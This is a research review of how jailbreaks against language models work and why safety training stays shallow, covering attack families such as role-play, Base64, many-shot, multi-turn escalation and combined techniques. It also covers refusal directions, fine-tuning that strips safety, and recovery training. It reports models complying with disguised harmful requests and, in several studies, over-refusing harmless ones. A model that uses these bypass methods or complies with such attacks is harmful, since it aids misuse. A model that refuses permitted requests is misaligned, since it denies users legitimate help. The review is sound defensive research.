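If a prompt that exploits competing objectives makes answering 1,000 times as likely as refusing in the reference model, the trained model refuses only 5% of the time. The prompt can also shrink the reward gap. Under mismatched generalisation, raters would still prefer a refusal, but the model hasn't learned to apply that preference to unfamiliar input. With the original ten-to-one odds in favour of answering, the model behaves as if the gap were zero and refuses 9% of the time. These two failures would be hard to tell apart from the replies alone.

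### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both now long out of date. They used 32 requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's safety tests, and labelled the replies by hand. They then tried the three best attacks on 317 requests they hadn't seen while designing the attacks.

At least one attack worked on each of the 32 requests for both models. On the larger set, at least one worked on 96% of requests to GPT-4 and 99% of requests to Claude. Counting any successful attack favours the attacker, but it makes less difference than usual here because the best single attack worked on 93% of the larger set for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude.

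The table shows success rates on the 32 requests, where one request is worth about three percentage points.

| Change to the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Required opening that signals agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Required opening that is a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against typical refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and reply | 34% | 38% |
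| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 for the reply only | 6% | 3% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Best combination of techniques for each model | 94% | 84% |

Several rows are ablations, which change one part of an attack to see whether that part matters. The clearest result comes from the rules against refusal wording. Reversing them to encourage apologies and disclaimers produced an attack that never worked, so the content of the rules must have mattered, as the competing objectives explanation predicts, and not just the confusion a list of odd rules might cause. The evidence from the required opening is weaker. Replacing it with a neutral greeting cut the successes against GPT-4 from seven requests to two, which could be chance, and neither version worked on Claude.

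The Base64 results are harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues say that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply. But encoding only the request worked on three requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude, while encoding only the reply worked on two requests to GPT-4 and one to Claude. Encoding both worked on about a third. Encoding the reply as well shouldn't add so much if unfamiliar input were the whole problem. The researchers suggest that what the model has already written in its reply influences whether it refuses, which is also why requiring a particular opening can work. Their main example of mismatched generalisation may therefore depend partly on the same weakness as their main example of competing objectives. Alternatively, safety training may never have covered refusals written in Base64.

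The researchers also take the success of attacks designed around their explanations as support for those explanations. This is weak evidence, because the role-play prompt, taken from a website where users share jailbreaks, beat two of the three designed combinations on GPT-4. Without access to the models' weights, the researchers could confirm their explanations only indirectly.

### Families of jailbreak

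Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogue 116 jailbreaks and tested nine on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Many known attacks belong to one of five families:

- Role-play and fiction mainly exploit competing objectives, because a refusal would break the story. An attack based on nested stories worked on 42% of harmful requests in Mia and colleagues' test.
- Unusual formats mainly exploit mismatched generalisation. In the same test, a cipher worked on 40% of requests and an attack that used computer code on 62%.
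- Less-used languages exploit the same gap, because safety training may not carry over to them. The translation attack that scored 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another belongs to this family.
- Many examples in a long prompt set up a pattern of compliance that a refusal would break. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report that this worked less than 5% of the time on OpenAI's o1 models, but up to 25% when the requests were in the past tense.
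- Gradual escalation over several turns exploits safeguards that consider one message at a time. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, put the success rate of one such attack, Crescendo, at over 70%.

These rates come from different models, requests and judges, so they can't be used to rank the families. They also go out of date. GCG, one of the best-known attacks of 2023, failed on every request in Mia and colleagues' test.

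Attacks that use ciphers or rare languages may become more dangerous as models improve. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that these attacks often got past refusals but produced poor answers, probably because the models weren't fluent in the cipher or language. A more fluent model would give better answers, unless its safety training had also improved.

### Combined techniques

Wei and colleagues' strongest attacks combined several simple ones. Safety training can't include an example of every combination, so it has to generalise. Shida and colleagues tested this generalisation on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by combining an educational framing, an expert role and a demand that the model assess its own answer. The attack success rate rose from 14.3% with the educational framing alone to 71.4% with all three. They conclude that the model had learned to resist each technique but not the combination.

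The experiment doesn't quite show this. The researchers wrote ten requests in each of seven categories, but their table counts successful categories, not requests. One category out of seven is 14.3% and five are 71.4%. If one harmful reply was enough for a category to count, as few as 5 of the 70 requests may have worked.

The table also has no result for the expert role or the self-assessment alone. Versions with the self-assessment succeeded in at least three categories, while those without it succeeded in at most two. Adding the expert role to the other two techniques made no difference. The self-assessment alone might therefore have worked as well as the full combination.

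*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence from a much larger test. The researchers collected 67 techniques, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. In July 2026 they tested leading chat models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert, using requests about weapons and hacking. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas.

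| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

So developers can defend against many combinations, including ones they have presumably never seen. But the test covered whole services, including any filters around the models. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request before Claude Fable 5 could answer, so its zeros are weak evidence of how well the model's own training generalises. OpenAI's service let through nearly all the plain requests about chemical weapons, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused them itself. The model's training may explain more of the result in that case, although filters could still have caught the jailbroken versions. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which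 can work where fixed prompts fail.

### Whether larger models are safer

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will still have competing objectives, because these come from what training rewards. RLHF's KL penalty, for instance, makes safety compete with plausible text. They argue that mismatched generalisation could even get worse with scale, because a larger model can read more kinds of input and safety training has to cover them all. Base64, for example, became a problem only when models could read it.

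Their own results also show the opposite trend. The popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller model, and 75% of requests to GPT-4. GPT-4 also had more safety training, so size may not explain the difference.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, better separated the effects of model size and safety training. They first trained models of different sizes to classify text, without any safety training, and attacked them by adding strings of tokens meant to cause mistakes. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time but the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size alone was therefore an unreliable defence, at least against classification errors, which are not the same as jailbreaks.

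They then attacked safety-trained chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests. Each larger model, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, was harder to jailbreak. The researchers think that larger models learn more from each safety example. In a separate experiment with classifiers, larger models needed fewer examples of attacks to learn to resist them, though the training took more computing power. If attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker still gained an advantage, but a smaller one against larger models.

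Among leading models, resistance to attacks seems to depend much more on the developer's effort than on the model's general ability. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Those scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, and over 7 hours in another released six months later. The institute attributes such progress mainly to extra layers of defence and faster repairs.

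Wei and colleagues were therefore right that scale alone wouldn't be enough. But their conclusion that jailbreaks involve "issues that cannot be fixed by more data and scale" now looks too strong if "fixed" means making attacks much harder. If it means eliminating them, the claim still holds, because AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

They recommended that safety mechanisms be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a request written in it. That advice has held up well, and AISI likewise warns that attackers can write in a language or code that the model understands but a weaker monitor doesn't. Jailbreaks that still work may also be more useful to attackers on stronger models, because those models lost less accuracy when Zhu and colleagues jailbroke them.

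### Whether reasoning helps

A model that reasons before answering has a chance to notice the real purpose of a disguised request and recall the relevant rules. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by letting o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them on the attacks. They applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests. The worst tenth of the replies to each request got steadily less harmful as the models reasoned more.

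Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. That is an improvement, but a determined attacker can easily make 23 attempts.

Extra reasoning didn't help against a program that kept rewriting requests until one worked. Zaremba and colleagues say that many of the rewritten requests no longer showed any harmful intent, so answering them may not have broken OpenAI's rules. The judge counted these answers as successful attacks because it compared them with the original requests. This is a fair objection to the measurement, but an attacker can still use the information.

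McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that reasoning helps most when the attack resembles something in the model's training data. They tested image-reading models on pictures altered to cause mistakes. For one reasoning model, thinking longer added little protection until the researchers trained its image-reading component on altered pictures. If text jailbreaks work the same way, reasoning can help safety training work against more attacks but can't replace it. That is a guess, since misreading a picture is quite different from answering a harmful request.

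Reasoning also gives attackers something new to exploit. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made open models less secure if attackers could access the reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), researchers inserted harmful questions into models' reasoning, and the smallest model in each family resisted them best.

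Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals even when the prompt contains no jailbreak. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared open chat models with versions trained further to reason about subjects such as mathematics and programming. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of plain harmful requests, while the reasoning versions complied with 60% to 95%. The reasoning versions often reasoned their way into complying, for example by assuming that someone asking how to steal credit card details was a security professional.

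The judge counted anything rated 2 or more on a harm scale from 1 to 5 as harmful, which is a low threshold. But the original models faced the same threshold, so the increase is hard to dismiss. Including just 50 examples of safe reasoning in one model's training raised its refusal rate above 95%.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

Adding safety examples of the missing kind should close a gap in safety training without much harm to the model's other abilities. When objectives compete, though, training the model to refuse more should make it somewhat less helpful. Claude v1.3 shows signs of both problems. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and none of the role-play attacks worked. But it also refused a harmless request made inside the same role-play prompts, which is the loss of helpfulness expected when objectives compete. Other kinds of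 attack still worked, as expected if the training covered only role-play.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a mixed result. Researchers trained a model to refuse to continue three kinds of unfinished harmful text, but it became more vulnerable to most other kinds of unfinished text. Its refusals also improved more on complete prompts than on the unfinished ones used in training. The paper suggests that refusing partway through a text conflicts with the model's tendency to write coherently.

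The explanations also differ on which models an attack should work on. An attack that exploits a coverage gap should fail on models that can't read the input, work on models that can, and stop working once safety training covers that kind of input. Base64 prompts, for example, failed on GPT-3.5 because it couldn't read them, but worked on GPT-4. An attack based on competing objectives should work on any model that follows instructions well, including a fairly weak one.

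Another test is to ask a model whether a request is harmful. If a model recognises the harm but answers anyway, it doesn't lack the relevant knowledge, which seems to point to competing objectives. Yong and Bach's reasoning models labelled 95% to 99% of the harmful requests as unsafe, yet answered most of them. But a few safety examples were enough to restore refusals, so a gap in training coverage is also plausible. The models may have kept the ability to recognise harm but lost the tendency to refuse. *HARC* (2026) reports that the internal signals for harm and refusal are largely separate in some layers of two small models, so this is possible. Mismatched generalisation makes a clear prediction for this test only if it specifies whether recognition or refusal failed to carry over.

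The labels often just redescribe the failure when they are applied after the fact, since one can always say that the model put helpfulness ahead of safety or that safety training didn't cover the prompt. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes jailbreaks written as poems to mismatched generalisation and those written as tales to competing objectives, but says that both probably act at once. Shida and colleagues present their combined attack as evidence of mismatched generalisation, though it uses an educational framing, which they list as an example of competing objectives.

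The labels are more useful when they predict which change to a prompt will make it fail, as they did with the reversed rules in 2023. In the recognition test, Timm and colleagues asked four leading models to classify 360 harmful requests in their plain form. Each model labelled or blocked all of them as harmful, except for one request that Grok 4.5 considered safe. The test would be more useful if it also included the jailbroken versions, because the results would show whether the disguise hides the harm from a model or only stops the model from refusing.

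## What safety training leaves unchanged in the model

Safety training changes a base model less than the chat model's behaviour suggests. On harmful requests, it mostly changes the first few words of the reply. Training against toxicity makes the parts of the network that promote insults less active but leaves them almost intact. Researchers found this by comparing models' text and the numbers inside their networks before and after training. Most of the models in these studies are small and open, because outsiders can't inspect closed ones.

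### The first few tokens of a refusal

Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The chat version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

To see where in a reply safety training has its effect, the researchers paired each request with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave a chat model and its base model the same request and the same first part of the answer, then compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next token. At position k, the difference is the KL divergence

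KL(π_chat(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) || π_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁))

where the dot stands for every possible next token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Further into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next word much as the base model did. The protection therefore weakens once an answer has begun compliantly.

Qi and colleagues also tested base models, which have had no safety training, by starting their replies with a stock refusal and letting them continue. Without the refusal, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With it, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on which of five phrases they used, and "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best. The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to help,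 and the models had learned that pattern in pretraining.

So a developer could get most of the benefit of safety training just by making a few opening words more likely, and the KL measurements suggest this is largely what happened. But with the same five openings, the chat models gave no harmful answers, so their training must have had some effect beyond the opening.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

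The probability of a reply is the product of its next-token probabilities, so training can make a harmful reply rare by lowering only the first one. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has started, finishes it with probability 0.9. The probability of the full answer is then 0.45. If training cuts the probability of starting to 0.001, the probability of the full answer falls to 0.0009, even though the probability of finishing an answer once started is still 0.9.

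Ordinary safety training does little to lower the probability that a model will continue a harmful reply once it has begun one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and people don't naturally write half of a dangerous answer and then refuse to continue. In RLHF, the model is rewarded or penalised for replies it writes itself. Once it opens almost every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful opening, so RLHF has few chances to penalise it for continuing from one.

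The ideal RLHF model multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by exp(r / λ). If all replies with a certain harmful opening have the same low reward, they get the same multiplier, and their relative probabilities don't change. After that opening, the ideal model therefore gives every continuation the same probability as the reference model does. A reply that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal might earn a higher reward, but the reference model rarely writes one. If 0.1% of its replies with that opening turn into refusals, a reward gap of 2 with λ at 0.5 raises the share to only about 5%.

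*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why safety training mainly affects the first tokens of a refusal. Given those tokens, a base model can already predict much of the rest, so training on the later tokens changes its weights little. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the adjustment to that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.9 when p is 0.1 but 0.01 when p is 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that learning concentrates on the early tokens if the probabilities of later ones approach 1.

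The proof describes an extreme version of what happens, because real probabilities don't get that high. In the two Llama base models the researchers measured, the average levelled off at around 0.5. They point out that this is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do. But 1 − p is then still 0.5, so later tokens should get a weaker but not negligible training signal.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the position of the tokens instead. An early token influences the prediction of every later one, so the weights behind it receive a training signal from many positions, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction. The two explanations have different implications for a remedy. If the model learns little from later tokens because they are predictable, it should learn more from unpredictable ones, wherever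 they appear in the reply.

### Training a model to return to a refusal

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to refuse even in the middle of a harmful answer, where a refusal is normally very unlikely. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the model learned to refuse immediately, and the other half it learned to break off and refuse when the reply already contained 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

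The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. GCG is an automated search for a string of tokens that makes a model comply.

| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests from AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
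| Varied sampling settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, requests from MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The improvement in the first two rows isn't surprising, because they closely resemble the training examples. The other rows are better evidence, because the training included neither GCG nor unusual sampling settings. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

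Further training can also undo a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues trained the original model on 100 harmful examples, and in six steps its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's probabilities changed most for the first few tokens of its answers. When they repeated the attack with a penalty on changes to these probabilities, strongest for the first five tokens, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. It could still learn harmless tasks nearly as well. This supports the idea that the opening of an answer matters most for refusals.

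Recovery training helps, but *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that it mostly moves the point of failure further into the answer. When a reply already contained 500 tokens of harmful text, a version of Gemma 2 9B with this training returned to a refusal for 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the untreated model. The test looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it would miss replies that became harmless without one.

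Lyu and colleagues argue that making refusals deeper doesn't fully solve the problem. They found that a reply can turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal, and a model trained only to start with a refusal, or to recover early, may not resist this. Their method places harmful fragments at random points in a refusal, picks the one the model is most likely to continue, and trains the model to return to refusing after it. The method improved resistance to such disruptions and did about as well as other methods against several common jailbreaks.

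*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reused Qi and colleagues' recipe on a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the reply already contained 10 harmful tokens, the attack success rate was 81.5% for the original model and 0.6% for the copy. The full SafeThinker system first estimates how risky a request is. It refuses obvious threats, sends apparently safe requests to the copy, and uses both models for uncertain ones, switching to the copy if their predictions diverge. On the same test, the full system's rate was 3.3%, slightly worse than the copy alone, probably because the original model still had some influence. The full system did better against jailbreaks based on nested fiction, with a rate of zero compared with 6.6% for the copy alone.

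### Deciding before answering

If the start of a reply determines the rest, developers can train a model to start by deciding whether to comply. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to begin every reply with a short assessment of what the user wants and a one-word decision to comply or refuse, before giving the answer. They used reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmless conversations and conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns. Because they knew which conversations were harmful, a simple rule could check whether the decision was right, without a judge.

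| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five multi-turn tests | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies, attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

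The safety gains are large, though the smallest absolute gain is Llama's on conversations written by human attackers. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but that seems to understate it, since both models refuse more than half of the harmless requests in one test. XSTest and XSB use harmless requests that look harmful, so the models would refuse far less often in ordinary use.

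Part of the gain came from the format alone. Qwen's average rose from 46.1% to 71.8% when it was instructed to assess and decide but given no extra training, which was more than half of the total improvement. Llama's rose only from 59.9% to 66.3%. The researchers also forced models without the extra training to write "refuse" as their decision, and every reply that followed was safe. This is the same effect that made base models safer when their replies began with an apology.

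### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

All of the results so far concern refusal and harmful compliance. Research on what training does to offensive language has mostly looked inside the network, and much of it examines the feed-forward blocks. Each layer of a transformer has one. After attention has mixed information between tokens, the feed-forward block changes each token's vector separately, using thousands of units called neurons. For a token with vector x, the block adds

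Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The dot product x · kᵢ is large when x points in a similar direction to the key. The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into nearly zero. The result, mᵢ, is the neuron's activation, which determines how much of the value vector the block adds to x. Each value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

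Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for value vectors that promote toxic words in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's final vectors, on 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it was right 94% of the time. The probe is a vector that points in a "toxic" direction, so they picked out the 128 value vectors most similar to it. Many of these promoted swearwords. Others promoted words such as "delusional" and "arrogant", or "coward" and "disgrace".

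To check that these vectors affect the output, Lee and colleagues used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that are especially likely to lead to toxic text. GPT-2's continuations had an average Perspective score of 0.453. Subtracting one toxic value vector from the final layer lowered the average to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's vector lowered it to 0.245.

The researchers then trained GPT-2 with DPO on pairs in which the preferred reply was an ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence and the rejected one was toxic. The average toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights barely changed and the toxic value vectors were still there. After training, each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the same set before training, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

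Training changed how often the network used the toxic neurons. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted x away from these neurons' keys. Suppose a toxic neuron has x · k = 1, which gives an activation of about 0.84. If the shift lowers x · k to −0.5, the activation becomes about −0.15, and the neuron no longer promotes its insult. Neither k nor v has to change. Lee and colleagues think the penalty for diverging from the reference model encourages such small, scattered changes.

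The researchers also brought the toxicity back by making just seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate. This raised the average toxicity score to 0.458, slightly above its original level. GPT-2 had therefore kept its ability to produce abuse.

One weakness of the study is that the researchers used the same probe to generate the toxic half of the training pairs and to decide which vectors counted as toxic. DPO may have learned to bypass those vectors partly because the same probe shaped the training examples.

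### From toxic neurons to toxic subspaces

Later work confirmed that DPO barely changes the weights but found that toxic neurons explain little of its effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (first titled *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*), Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained four models with DPO. They then set only the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by reducing those neurons' activations, this should have lowered toxicity almost as much as the full training.

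The table gives average Detoxify scores on the same 1,199 prompts.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues studied, but about 3% or less in Llama and Gemma.

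According to Yang and colleagues, DPO makes small changes to the activations of nearly all neurons. It lowers the activations of neurons that push the token's vector towards toxicity and raises those of neurons that push it away. Splitting each kind by whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO gives the four groups in the last column. Changing the activations of all four groups together reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and almost as much in the other two.

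That result is less impressive than it looks because the four groups include only the neurons that moved away from toxicity during DPO, a little over half of the total. The rest moved towards toxicity and partly cancelled the benefit, so leaving them out gives the four groups an advantage over DPO. The experiment shows that the effect is spread widely, but it doesn't explain why DPO moved almost half of the neurons towards toxicity.

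Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) also found in *GloSS over Toxicity* that toxic neurons are a poor target. Strengthening them in GPT-2 medium made the output much more toxic, but suppressing them lowered the toxicity score by less than 0.08. Lee and colleagues got a much larger drop by subtracting a single toxic vector from the final layer, probably because this counteracts the push toward toxic output whatever its source. Suppressing a neuron removes only that neuron's contribution, and thousands of others can still push in the same direction.

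Duan and colleagues describe toxicity as a subspace (all the combinations of a few directions) that many layers share. They extracted a candidate direction from each layer by comparing toxic and non-toxic text. The five most toxic directions came from layers 14 to 21 and were nearly identical. However, the researchers chose those five by how many words from a list of bad words each direction promoted. Directions that promote the same swearwords are bound to be similar, so this is weak evidence that the whole network shares a single subspace. Better evidence is that removing the shared subspace lowered toxicity more than removing a separate subspace for each layer.

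Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, defined the subspace by its effects. They measured which changes to the final layer's vectors would most affect the probability of toxic words, then reduced the vectors' movement in those directions as the model generated text. Toxicity fell by 38% in Mistral 7B, and adding the method to earlier techniques improved their results. The final layer feeds directly into the choice of the next word, so weakening directions that favour toxic words in that layer will almost inevitably make those words rarer. The method is useful for reducing toxicity, but its success is little evidence of how earlier layers produce it.

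All of these studies identify toxicity largely through individual words, and three of the four scored the results with Detoxify, which gives high scores to swearing regardless of intent. They therefore mainly show how models produce swearwords and crude insults. A model could represent veiled hate quite differently.

### Refusal directions

Refusal seems to have a simpler internal mechanism than toxicity. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found that refusal in each model largely depends on a single direction in the network's vectors. When they suppressed activity along this direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added activity along it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model asked for three health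 benefits of yoga replied that the information could be dangerous.

This helps explain how some jailbreaks work. Arditi and colleagues found that strings like those GCG produces weaken the signal along the refusal direction, even though the prompt still contains the harmful request.

But the direction doesn't control refusal completely. With it suppressed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. This difference suggests that refusal also depends on something else. Qwen 7B complied with 75% to 79% either way, so models seem to differ in how many ways they can arrive at a refusal.

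Later studies found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two of these studies. Wollschläger and colleagues found "cones" of refusal directions, in which a few basic directions can be mixed in infinitely many ways and each mixture can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it, and could change either one without changing the other. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while leaving the model's signal for harm intact.

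*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 types of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks the model can't perform. Each type had its own direction. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to 0, meaning the two directions were almost unrelated. Yet pushing the model along any of these directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded.

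Geometry explains part of this. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving the model's activity 10 units along one also moves it 5 units along the other, so a strong enough push along either activates what they share. When Joad and colleagues broke the network's activity down into smaller components, they found a core set shared across types of refusal and others specific to each type.

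Suppressing a direction revealed more differences than adding to it. When the researchers suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the model mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds, but it still turned down 30% to 50% of requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. The single direction that Arditi and colleagues found therefore describes safety refusals in these models well, but describes refusal in general poorly.

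Developers can use these findings in training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes DeepRefusal, a training method that randomly disturbs the refusal direction and starts some replies with harmful text, so that the model learns to refuse despite both. This extends recovery training from the words of the reply to the network's internal signals.

### Evidence from larger models

Tests on larger models give some support to the findings about refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, return to a refusal when their reply already contains harmful text. After 25 tokens of harmful text, gpt-oss did so less than 10% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer passages, but its rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens. The concentration of safety at the start of a reply therefore isn't limited to Llama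 2, although these tests measured only behaviour and didn't compare the models with their base versions.

The same study found that open models still carry an internal signal of harm even when they fail to refuse. At intervals during a reply, the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A simple classifier could then tell from the network's vectors at that marker whether the reply was harmful, with over 99.5% accuracy. Using the classifier to stop harmful replies worked almost every time, even 2,500 tokens in. In Claude Sonnet 4, whose internal vectors the researchers couldn't read, inserting the marker alone raised the refusal rate above 95% after 500 harmful tokens. These models evidently had the information needed to refuse, but rarely used it after the opening of a reply.

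In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, refuses requests. They studied features, which are patterns of activity in the model that researchers can often match to a concept, and found several dozen that consistently contributed to refusals. Some responded to particular dangers, such as hacking tools, and were active mostly on text like that used in pretraining. These fed into more general features for harmful requests, which were active mainly in conversations with a user. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model to recognize many separate kinds of harm and that safety training then connects them to refusal.

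That would fit the results from small models, in which safety training adds a response without removing what the model already had. It also offers another reading of the single refusal direction, which Lindsey and colleagues suspect may represent harm in general more than the act of refusing. However, their method captures only part of what the network does and leaves out how attention selects which information to combine.

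In one jailbreak that researchers traced, the prompt disguised a dangerous word. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the word letter by letter without combining the letters into a concept, so nothing triggered a refusal before it began to answer. Partway through the first sentence, the features for harmful requests became active, but the probability of switching to a refusal was still only about 5%. The model finished the sentence and then refused. The pressure to complete a grammatical sentence seems to have delayed the refusal, which is a small-scale example of competing objectives.

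The same pressure can prolong a refusal. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes, Chen and Lindsey (2025) describe a harmless question about how to detect a bomb, in which "bomb" was spelled with spaces between the letters. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with "I do not provide" and then declined to give advice about creating explosives, which the user had not asked for. Once it had started to refuse, the model apparently completed the sentence with something it would normally refuse to do.

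For toxicity, the evidence from large models is thinner. No study has traced DPO's effect on individual neurons in a leading chat model, and the share of that effect explained by toxic neurons varied about tenfold across four small models, so the exact mechanism may not apply to large ones. There is better evidence for the broader finding that training leaves in place what a model uses to produce abuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. In the base model, the feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It was still present in the finished chat model, where jailbreaks that assign a persona activated it more than other jailbreaks did.

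In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open-weight models and searched a million web documents for the features' likely source. The closest matches were stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give harmful responses up to 62% of the time, and weakening these features largely restored good behavior in models that had learned to misbehave. These features cover deception and manipulation as well as abusive language, so they are broader than the toxic vectors in GPT-2.

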